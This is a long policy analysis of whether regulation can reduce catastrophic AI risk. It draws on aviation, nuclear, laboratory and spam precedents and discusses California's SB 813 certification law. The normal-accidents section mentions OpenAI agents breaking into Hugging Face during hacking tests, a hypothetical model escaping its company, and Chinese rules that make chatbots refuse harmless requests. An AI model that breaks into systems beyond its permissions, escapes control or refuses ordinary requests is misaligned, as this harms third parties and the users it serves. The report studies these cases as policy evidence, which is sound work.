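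The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers to examine everything. A congressional investigation published in 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know.

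Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours, but this limit did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had classified a failure of MCAS, an automated flight-control system, as less than catastrophic, so it did not apply the limit to MCAS. California's SB 53 similarly lets AI developers decide which abilities count as dangerous.

The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. After the first, its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the aircraft within a day of the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA did not let the MAX carry passengers again until November 2020.

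The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are strong evidence that a powerful regulator will not always recognise danger and act in time, but they are much weaker evidence against regulation in general. According to Boeing, the fatal accident rate for commercial jets was 60% lower from 2016 to 2025 than in the previous decade, even counting both crashes.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear accidents are rare enough that the record is hard to interpret. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four accidents in which the core of a power reactor melted. They happened at Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for a combined 14,766 years. The observed frequency is therefore:

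4 ÷ 14,766 = 0.00027, or one core melt every 3,700 reactor-years

That is 2.7 times the American benchmark of one in 10,000, but four accidents are too few to prove that reactors miss the benchmark. Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, which includes the benchmark. If every reactor had exactly met the benchmark, the expected number of core melts would have been about 1.5, and the chance of four or more would have been about 6%.

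The answer also depends on which accidents are counted. Rose and Sweeting count the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because the same tsunami disabled all three reactors. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any event that damaged a reactor core. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, recognises only three significant accidents. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US nuclear regulator, gives a figure for American reactors and cites a broad count by Cochran that includes early experimental reactors.

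| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011), including early reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| Visualizing Energy, any core damage | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| Rose and Sweeting, with Fukushima as three | 6 | 14,766 | 2,500 reactor-years |
| Rose and Sweeting, with Fukushima as one | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 reactor-years |
| Siu and colleagues, American light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 reactor-years |
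| World Nuclear Association | 3 | 20,000 | 6,700 reactor-years |

Siu and colleagues consider worldwide averages like these too coarse for regulatory decisions, because they treat all reactors as identical and ignore the improvements made after each accident. Regulators prefer to calculate each plant's risk by tracing the ways it could fail and adding up their probabilities. Recent calculations for American reactors range from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 a year.

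The weakness of this method is that it can miss failures nobody has thought of. After Fukushima, critics complained that such calculations had given much lower figures than the accident record and had not predicted what happened there. Siu and colleagues reject much of this criticism but accept that a large gap between calculation and experience should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. Experts may also be too quick to dismiss accidents abroad. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* identifies "we don't build our reactors that way" as a common reaction.

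There is some evidence that reactor operators have learned from experience. In one dataset, Rose and Sweeting found that the annual chance of a reported incident or accident at a reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. A smaller dataset, limited to more serious events, showed no clear improvement after the earliest years.

The best evidence that safety requirements reduced the harm from nuclear accidents comes from comparing Three Mile Island with Chernobyl. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the reactor stood inside a strong containment building, and the World Nuclear Association reports that no one's health was harmed. Chernobyl had no such building. The explosion and radiation sickness killed 30 people within about three months, and a United Nations study estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die of cancer. The reactors also differed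 in other ways, so containment does not explain the whole difference in harm.

Nuclear regulation has reduced harm without eliminating accidents. At the rate Rose and Sweeting observed, the world's 443 reactors would have about three core melts in 25 years.

### The regulator at Fukushima

The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 was about 14 metres high, more than twice the height the plant could withstand. It flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. In July 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

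The main nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that regulators had repeatedly let the industry avoid or delay costly precautions. In the early 1990s, a second safety body considered whether plants should have to prepare for a long loss of electric power, and it asked the operators for reasons not to require this. Regulators also knew that the plant needed reinforcement against earthquakes to meet new guidelines. According to the commission's report, quoted in Scientific American, they left that work to be done "autonomously by the operator".

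In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company did not build higher defences, and it did not give the regulator that estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the centre of the 2011 earthquake but shut down safely, largely because its operator had chosen decades earlier to build on higher ground. A cautious company can therefore make up for a weak regulator, but the public then depends on the company's judgement.

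Japan's government depended on nuclear power, and even after the triple meltdown at Fukushima it resumed using it before setting up a more independent regulator. The prime minister, worried about energy supplies, restarted a reactor at Ohi in early July 2012, days before the commission investigating the accident published its report. Japan set up the new regulator that September.

### High-containment laboratories

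Laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a closer comparison to the worst AI risks than aircraft are, because a germ that escapes can spread far beyond the laboratory. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease. She died on 11 September, the last person known to have died of smallpox. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but a court later acquitted the university of safety offences, and the route remains disputed. Official advisers had inspected the laboratory and let its work continue, although it did not meet the World Health Organization's standards.

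The number of laboratories with smallpox then fell until only two officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. No known outbreak has occurred since. Keeping the virus in fewer places made it much easier to control, although in 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on a US government campus in Maryland.

Other laboratories have had worse accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. In 2004 researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one researcher's mother.

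In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from a site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains. The government department that regulated the site also funded work there. A review recommended separating the two roles, and the Health and Safety Executive took over the inspections.

Regulation has not eliminated escapes of dangerous germs from laboratories. Containment rules very probably reduce them, since sealed rooms and filtered air block known routes, but nobody can say by how much. There is no complete worldwide count of escapes or of the hours that researchers work with these germs, so nobody can calculate an escape rate the way they can calculate a rate for reactors. Even a low rate might not be reassuring, because a single escape could spread worldwide. An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned almost unchanged in 1977 and spread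 around the world, and many virologists suspect that a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial caused its return.

### Computer crime and spam

Yampolskiy gives no figures for his comparison with laws against hacking, viruses and spam. The available numbers mostly support his pessimism about those laws. When the US Congress passed its main anti-spam law in 2003, about half of all email was spam. By 2009, security companies estimated the share at nearly 90%. The law allowed unsolicited advertising as long as the sender was honest about its source and let people unsubscribe. Many spammers ignored the law, and many worked abroad.

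Spam has since fallen back to around half of email, and filters built by email companies keep most of it away from users. People are therefore better protected mainly because of private defences.

The trend is worse for hacking and online fraud, the one comparison in which regulation may not even have reduced the total harm. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024. These figures depend on victims' reports and include many kinds of fraud, and losses might have been higher without criminal law.

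Spam also offers some support for the dependence argument. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company that many spammers used. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but recovered within months as the spammers moved elsewhere. In 2011, computer scientist Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam, traced the payments, and found that three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied. Pressure on those banks could hurt spammers more than a fine that nobody could collect.

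Spammers were therefore easiest to restrain where they depended on a service with few substitutes. If the same is true of AI, frontier developers should be easier to control than spammers because they depend on so few chip suppliers, but people who misuse open-weight models should be no easier to control than spammers.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not expect and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack to stop it. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake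 in one department rarely affects another within minutes.

Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example. A pump failure stopped the normal flow of cooling water, and valves that should have been open were closed, which blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling. None of these faults was extraordinary, but together they misled trained operators until the core had begun to melt.

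Perrow thought safety measures could make the problem worse, because a backup system adds parts that can interact in new ways. He also saw a conflict over who should be in charge of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Because it is complex, people on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but because it is tightly coupled, there is no time to improvise and it needs strict central control. Perrow would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, limited genetic research and marine transport, and kept aviation while trying to improve it.

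Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor could stop a landing if the deck looked unsafe. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes without expecting punishment. Senior officers gave the orders during routine work, but in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions. These organisations combined central control with local freedom, which Perrow had thought impossible.

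In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the high-reliability theory, but found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The shooting set off alarms at other bases, including one in Wisconsin where the alarm was wrongly wired and gave the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. A defender of high-reliability theory could answer that the officer did stop them, and that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident.

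Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow never said how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period does not disprove his theory. High-reliability researchers mostly chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that the same habits would prevent accidents everywhere. Perrow's theory also explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He later accepted that Chernobyl and the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India were failures of management, not normal accidents. The 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima disaster are similar, because people at Boeing and at Fukushima's operator had information that could have prevented the deaths.

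Researchers have applied both theories to AI. In 2018 Matthijs Maas, a specialist in AI governance, argued that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are often opaque and tightly coupled to other systems. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich instead argued that year that people should use AI in high-stakes settings only if they and the AI can work together as a high-reliability organisation. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, recommended that AI developers adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations, including close attention to near misses.

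Perrow's theory fits groups of AI agents fairly well. The agents act within seconds and can interact in ways their developer did not plan, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. The high-reliability remedy is also relevant, because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests despite early warnings. But AI developers cannot yet judge whether a model is safe as confidently as sailors on a carrier can judge whether a landing is safe.

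### Which comparisons apply to AI?

A technology is easier to regulate when regulators can learn from many small accidents, engineers understand how it fails, it changes slowly, the danger is concentrated in a few places, and damage stays local. The table's entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Small accidents to learn from | Failures well understood | Slow change | Few sites | Damage stays local |
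|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Many | Yes | Yes | Few manufacturers, about 30,000 jets | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Some | Mostly | Yes | About 440 reactors | Usually within a region |
| High-containment laboratories | Some, poorly recorded | Partly | Fairly slow | Dozens at the strictest level | Not if an infection spreads |
| Computer crime and spam | Many | Mostly | No | No | Usually limited to the victims |
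| Frontier AI training | A growing number | No | No | Yes | Not in a catastrophe |
| Open-weight AI models | Many, mostly unrecorded | No | No | No | Not in a catastrophe |

Frontier AI compares most favourably with other dangerous technologies in how few sites a regulator would need to oversee. A regulator could more easily place inspectors in every company that trains the most capable models than in every airline. Smallpox research became safer when fewer laboratories held the virus, and a similar policy for AI would limit how many organisations could train or keep dangerous models. But a model is easy to copy, unlike a reactor or an airliner.

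The speed of change is a much greater problem. Aviation regulators can study a design for decades. In 2025, for example, a 46-year-old Boeing 727 was still carrying cargo in Colombia. A frontier model may have a successor within months, so if investigators take a year to explain an accident, as they often do in aviation, the developer may have replaced the model before they finish.

Even a prompt investigation of an AI failure might not produce a reliable repair. The Comet's investigators could reproduce the fault because metal fatigue follows regular physical laws. Engineers can strengthen a cabin and calculate how much more pressure it will withstand, but AI developers cannot make a comparable calculation for a retrained model.

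Small AI accidents now happen, and governments could quickly adopt aviation's methods of learning from them. They could set up an independent body to investigate AI accidents and a confidential system through which employees of one company could warn the others. These measures would help most against failures that first appear in a mild form.

Lessons from accidents would help AI regulators least if the first serious failure were a global catastrophe. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents involving commercial jets between 1959 and 2025. Each killed at most a few hundred people on board, and engineers and officials could then try to prevent the next one. AI regulators could not rely on hundreds of such lessons if a single accident could kill millions of people.

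## Could regulation make a catastrophe more likely?

Some critics argue that regulation would increase the risk of catastrophe. If they are right, effectiveness in the formula for residual risk would be negative, or the rule would increase the danger from people it does not cover. A safety law could then be worse than no law even if every company obeyed it.

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, expects government involvement to limit the benefits of AI while making its most dangerous parts worse. He accepts that AI companies may put the world at risk but doesn't think this is enough reason to involve governments more. He argues that politicians have little reason to worry about harm that would come much later or fall mostly on other countries, because they face their own voters every few years. They have stronger reasons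 to compete with rival states and to favour small, well-organised groups. They are therefore likely to neglect a long-term, worldwide danger such as loss of control, but they want powerful military AI.

Nuclear technology is a possible precedent, since governments regulated civilian reactors closely but had built roughly 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. In AI, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model. Tabarrok also thought in 2024 that no government was seriously considering rules against AI systems that act against human interests, but three American states have since passed laws that cover models evading human control.

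Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that people who advocate regulation already know governments' faults and judge the alternative to be worse. If governments stay out, companies decide for themselves, and their incentives have similar flaws. A company faces competition, answers to its investors, and can lose no more than it owns if its model kills millions of people. Governments' short-sightedness is therefore not enough to prove Tabarrok's case, though Kokotajlo's reply does not show that governments would do better.

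### Rules aimed at the wrong harms

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay on LessWrong, makes its case through short fictional scenes. In the first, a safety researcher, Alice, suspects that her company's new model has undiscovered dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work on a different problem. The model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings, and the regulator won't approve it until the company fixes this. The manager has already let Alice spend two months on her own concern, but he can't ignore the law, which Congress passed before anyone had invented the technique that worries her.

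The story assumes that companies cannot easily hire more people like Alice. If they could, the face-recognition rule would cost them money but would not reduce safety. The essay supports this assumption with a comparison to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. Critics say these boards make researchers do a lot of paperwork for harmless studies.

Some evidence suggests that AI rules address harms other than catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues found that existing rules mostly dealt with problems such as privacy and discrimination, not human extinction. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese developers have to check their models' political answers. *Nirvana AI Governance* adds that the same rules forbid so many outputs that they amount to a zero-risk standard, which makes chatbots more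 likely to refuse harmless requests. The suspension of Fable 5 may be another example, if Anthropic was right that the flaw it had to fix gave attackers nothing new.

Nobody has measured whether such rules reduce the time that companies spend on catastrophic risks. Rules aimed at those risks could increase it. Alice's manager prioritizes the face-recognition problem because the law requires it, so a law that required a search for dangerous abilities would have protected her investigation.

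A well-aimed rule can also become outdated. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many compute thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly among the most capable, because legislators wrote the thresholds before such models existed. He also expects trouble with any rule that treats a model as a finished product, because developers already update their models almost weekly and may soon have models that learn continually. He would regulate the company and all its models, including those it uses only internally.

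An outdated threshold usually just fails to reduce the risk, but it could increase the risk if it rewarded developers for gaining new abilities in ways officials do not monitor.

### False assurance

Official approval may make people less careful. Suppose a company's own safety work would remove 60% of the risk from a model, and a new law requires a checklist that removes 40%. If the company replaces its own work with the checklist, 60% of the risk remains instead of 40%, so the law has made a catastrophe more likely. If it does both, and each removes the same share as it would alone, only 24% remains.

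The Boeing 737 MAX is the best comparison from another industry. Foreign regulators relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the aircraft, and the agency had relied on Boeing. Each had some reason to think someone else had examined the design thoroughly.

There is little evidence of false assurance in AI so far, partly because most current laws do not involve approving models. A state that only publishes a company's safety framework has not endorsed it. But the US commerce secretary spoke of approving Fable 5 when its suspension ended. Customers could easily have taken this as a judgement on the whole model, although the work had concentrated on one way around its safeguards. False assurance is therefore a stronger objection to licensing than to disclosure rules, even though licensing gives governments more power to stop a dangerous model.

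### Development that moves elsewhere

In another scene from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a frightening film leads the United States to close its AI companies. Some researchers move to India and Australia, which the United States can't pressure because it needs their support against China. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but the work happens in countries that care less about safety. The safety research done in the United States in the meantime is nearly useless because it used systems that were too weak.

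John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made a more general version of this argument in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He reasoned that states could not verify a ban on research that needs so little visible equipment, and that they would not give up the military advantages of AI on trust. Countries that obeyed the ban would then fall behind those that cheated, leaving the most powerful systems with the less scrupulous governments. Frontier training now takes huge data centres, which weakens his point about equipment, but his point about military advantage still holds.

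A rule that drives some work elsewhere increases the total risk only if the added danger of that work outweighs the safety gained in the work that stays. Suppose a rule drives away 20% of the work it covers. If it halves the risk from the rest, the total risk rises only if the work that moved becomes more than three times as dangerous. If the rule removes 90% of the risk from the rest, the threshold is 4.6 times, and if it removes only 10%, the threshold is 1.4 times. Rules that are expensive to obey but do little for safety are therefore the most likely to increase the total risk.

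Safety rules have not yet caused a frontier developer to move abroad. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation, but it did not move their development. The evidence from chip controls is stronger. Ball thinks American export controls hindered Chinese developers but also led China to invest more in making its own chips, which could eventually make the controls useless.

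### Power in fewer hands

Rules can favour organisations that are good at dealing with officials. The LessWrong essay imagines a regulator that controls access to computing power and approves large requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors. Their forms are mostly filled in already, because officials designed the process around them. The regulator again rejects a request from a small group that wants to study how models work internally, which would put no one at risk. The essay compares this with American environmental law, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable energy projects.

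In the essay's last scene, a law forbids training a model above a compute threshold without a licence. The law makes useful open-weight models illegal, so everyone has to buy AI from a few companies. Those companies grow until they make most of the country's goods and dictate policy to the government.

Concentration could increase catastrophic risk because fewer independent researchers could examine the models, and because a company or government without rivals could use them to take power. But it could also reduce the risk, because a few developers can agree to slow down more easily than a hundred can, and smallpox became easier to control when fewer laboratories kept it. The essay mentions the advantage of easier agreement only sarcastically, and it doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

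So far, the high cost of computing has done much more than safety law to concentrate frontier AI in a few companies. The main duties in the American state laws apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, so these laws do little to protect the largest companies from competition. A licensing law that applied to small developers might give the largest companies much more protection.

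Other industries could also use a powerful regulator to their advantage. Ball expects teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies to lobby any central AI agency for rules that protect their jobs, such as a requirement for a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. *Becoming ungovernable* (Washington Examiner, 2023), a commentary first published by the American Enterprise Institute, adds that officials have to choose which dangers to guard against, and may choose the rules that help them and their supporters stay in power.

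Of the ways regulation could make a catastrophe more likely, concentrating power in the state has the best evidence from AI, which comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But the Pentagon acted under procurement law, so refusing to pass safety laws would not have prevented the dispute.

### Slower safety research

A rule that slows AI development may also slow the research that would make AI safer. Researchers often need the newest models, because weaker ones may not have the abilities or faults they want to study. In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily paused training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. A legal ban with the same scope would also have stopped some safety tests.

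McGinnis wanted the government to pay for safety research instead of regulating. Panels of computer scientists and other experts would award grants for work on AI that stays friendly to people, much as panels of scientists do for medical research. He hoped this would help safe AI arrive before dangerous AI. Safe AI might then help people foresee and manage other threats, so delaying it would also have drawbacks.

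Grants avoid several of the other problems. They give researchers no reason to move abroad, and they do not require officials to decide which models are safe. But they do not make companies use what researchers discover. If a new safeguard makes a model slower or more expensive, a developer may leave it out unless a law or its customers demand it. Governments can also fund research and regulate at the same time, and regulators badly need better tests. McGinnis therefore gives strong reasons to fund research, but much weaker reasons not to regulate.

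Careful wording could reduce most of these dangers. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| How regulation could raise the risk | Evidence from AI | What a law could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| It aims at the wrong harms | Some, but nobody has measured the effect on safety work | Cover only catastrophic risks, or give them separate staff |
| It becomes outdated | Good for thresholds missing new models, weak for added risk | Let an agency update the details, and set an expiry date |
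| It gives false assurance | Little; mostly an analogy with aviation | State exactly what officials checked, and keep the developer liable |
| It moves development abroad | None for safety rules, some for chip controls | Cover everyone who sells in the country |
| It favours a few companies | Little; mostly an analogy with environmental law | Exempt small developers, or help them comply |
| It gives the state too much power | Good, but from procurement and export law | Require a judge's approval for emergency orders |
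| It slows safety research | Little | Exempt safety research, and give researchers computing power |

Some of these remedies conflict. Exempting small developers prevents the law from favouring large ones, but a small company could then build a dangerous model outside the rules. An exemption for safety research would tempt companies to describe ordinary development as safety work.

### Comparison with unregulated competition

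All these mechanisms describe how real governments might fail, so they should be compared with how real companies behave without rules, not with an ideal market. *Nirvana AI Governance* takes its title from the economist Harold Demsetz, who criticised comparing the real world with an ideal one and calling any difference a failure. The paper warns regulators against assuming that their solutions have no drawbacks or that people could behave perfectly.

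Competition can discourage testing even when every company would prefer to be careful. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs another month of tests. If only one waits, it loses $500 million in sales. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. Each may release its model early because it expects the other to do so. A law that makes both wait removes that reason to release early, which neither company can do alone.

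Competition also gives companies some reasons to be safe, because customers avoid products that visibly fail. This incentive works poorly for a rare catastrophe, because a dangerous model may seem fine until the disaster happens.

The scenarios in the LessWrong essay mostly involve licences, bans or rationed computing. They are good reasons to write such laws carefully, but they have little bearing on a disclosure law like California's SB 53, which is too weak to drive companies abroad or give a few of them control of the market. But weak laws can also do little to stop a dangerous model, so a government that wants to reduce the risk further has to accept more of these dangers.

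### Private certification

Ball proposes a system that he thinks would avoid many of the problems of a central regulator. It would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these organisations, which sets safety standards and audits the developer every year.
3. Victims can't sue a certified developer for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.
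4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards or acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
5. The commission can also withdraw a certifier's licence, in which case all the developers it has certified lose their protection.

Ball expects private bodies to adopt new technology, including AI systems that test other AI systems, faster than a government agency would. He notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces chip controls, has outdated computers and too little money despite support from both parties. Several certifiers could also try different methods, whereas a single agency might impose a bad one on everybody.

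Ball defends the protection from lawsuits by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks a developer likewise cannot be responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose technology. The comparison is weaker for the most dangerous misuse. A model might provide instructions for making a biological weapon, which a telephone company does not do, and the model's developer can train it to refuse.

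This system could reduce the risk of misuse by making developers monitor their users and strengthen their safeguards. Certifiers could also pass safety information between companies that fear sharing it directly would break competition law. Ball would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped from the company and attacked strangers.

But the system depends on developers wanting to join. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay $10 billion because a customer misused its model. Protection from that lawsuit is worth about $10 million a year, plus any savings on legal costs and the benefit to its reputation. If a certifier demanded safety work costing $50 million a year, the developer might prefer to remain uncertified. The problem is worse for catastrophes that would cause more damage than the company could pay for,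 because protection from those lawsuits is worth far less to the company than the size of the damage would suggest.

Protecting certified developers from lawsuits also weakens an existing reason for them to be careful. Certification therefore lowers the risk only if the certifier's standards reduce it by more than the threat of lawsuits did. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Developers could then still be sued over a catastrophe, but fewer of them might seek certification.

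California has adopted part of this idea. The state's SB 813 came from Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. An early version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a later version, under which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that technology trade groups and the Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, opposed the bill.

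The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers developers much less. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and audits are voluntary. This preserves the threat of lawsuits but gives developers little reason to get one. The state must also announce that publishing its criteria for auditors does not mean it endorses any AI system, which should reduce false assurance. Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to study stronger measures, including stationing certified auditors inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

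### Competition between lenient certifiers

Certifiers that compete for customers may attract them by being lenient. Ball's main safeguard is the commission's power to withdraw a certifier's licence. If one developer causes serious harm after a careless audit, every developer with the same certifier could lose its protection. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

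This might work after a moderate accident, but after a global catastrophe it would be too late. The commission might also hesitate to use its power. If most large developers used the same certifier, withdrawing its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. There are also only a few frontier developers, so a certifier with five of them as customers could lose a fifth of its income by refusing to certify one.

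*Regulatory Markets*, the main inspiration for Ball's proposal, deals with part of the problem by making participation compulsory. Every company would have to hire a licensed private regulator. Governments would set the results they wanted, such as a low accident rate for driverless cars, and check whether each regulator achieved them. A developer could still look for the most lenient regulator.

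Judging regulators by results works for common harms such as car accidents and fraud, but hardly at all for catastrophes. If a lax certifier allowed a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 95% chance that nothing happened in its first five years. Its record would look as good as if it had allowed almost no risk. So officials would have to examine how the certifiers tested models, which requires the expertise that private certification is meant to supply.

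Leniency has been a real danger in other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities that the banks created. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

An experiment also provided evidence that better rules for auditors can help. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Many auditors falsely reported that emissions were just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less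 likely to report falsely that a factory obeyed the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

SB 813 does not require random assignment or central payment. It lets certifiers take money from the companies they assess if the payment is at market rates and does not depend on the result. A company therefore can't openly buy a verdict, but a certifier would still know that it could lose next year's contract by being strict. A state could adopt the Gujarat reforms for AI auditors fairly cheaply. The hardest part would be repeating the measurements, because a second inspector can't measure a model's safety as reliably as a factory's smoke.

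## How much do experts expect regulation to reduce the risk?

The researchers in Gujarat could measure the effect of better audits by comparing pollution across many factories. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. The available figures are therefore experts' judgements, and the experts were answering quite different questions.

### RAND's survey of legal measures

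Experts surveyed by RAND in January and February 2025 were not strongly optimistic that legal and policy measures would lead AI developers to make a catastrophe less likely (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The survey used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of measures anonymously, saw what the others answered and why, and could then revise their answers. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. Mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising.

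Compulsory measures probably ranked low in large part because of politics, and the ranking does not show that the experts expected audits to fail. The experts rated each category's feasibility as well as its desirability, and they became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

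Suppose mandatory audits would remove 40% of the risk but had only a 10% chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would remove 10% and had a 70% chance of adoption. The expected reduction is 4% for audits and 7% for voluntary standards. An expert could reasonably call the standards more promising even though audits, if enacted, would reduce the risk four times as much.

ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, gives average effectiveness ratings of 3.3 for measures aimed at developers, 3.0 for those aimed at users without malicious intent and 2.3 for those aimed at malicious users. These figures may be unreliable, because the summary doesn't state the scale and reports 16 experts where RAND reports 24. But the order is plausible, because a developer has a business to lose, while a malicious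 user may be running an open-weight model that no company monitors.

The experts answered before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. Illinois has since made annual audits compulsory from 2028, so at least one of the measures considered least promising was feasible in one state. The experts' doubts about the federal government have proved more accurate. Romanosky and colleagues expected progress to come mainly from states and voluntary action.

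### Safeguards against biological attacks

The best-known attempt to estimate how much safeguards would reduce the risk concerns biological weapons. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with good track records. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

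| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no assumption about AI's abilities | 0.3% |
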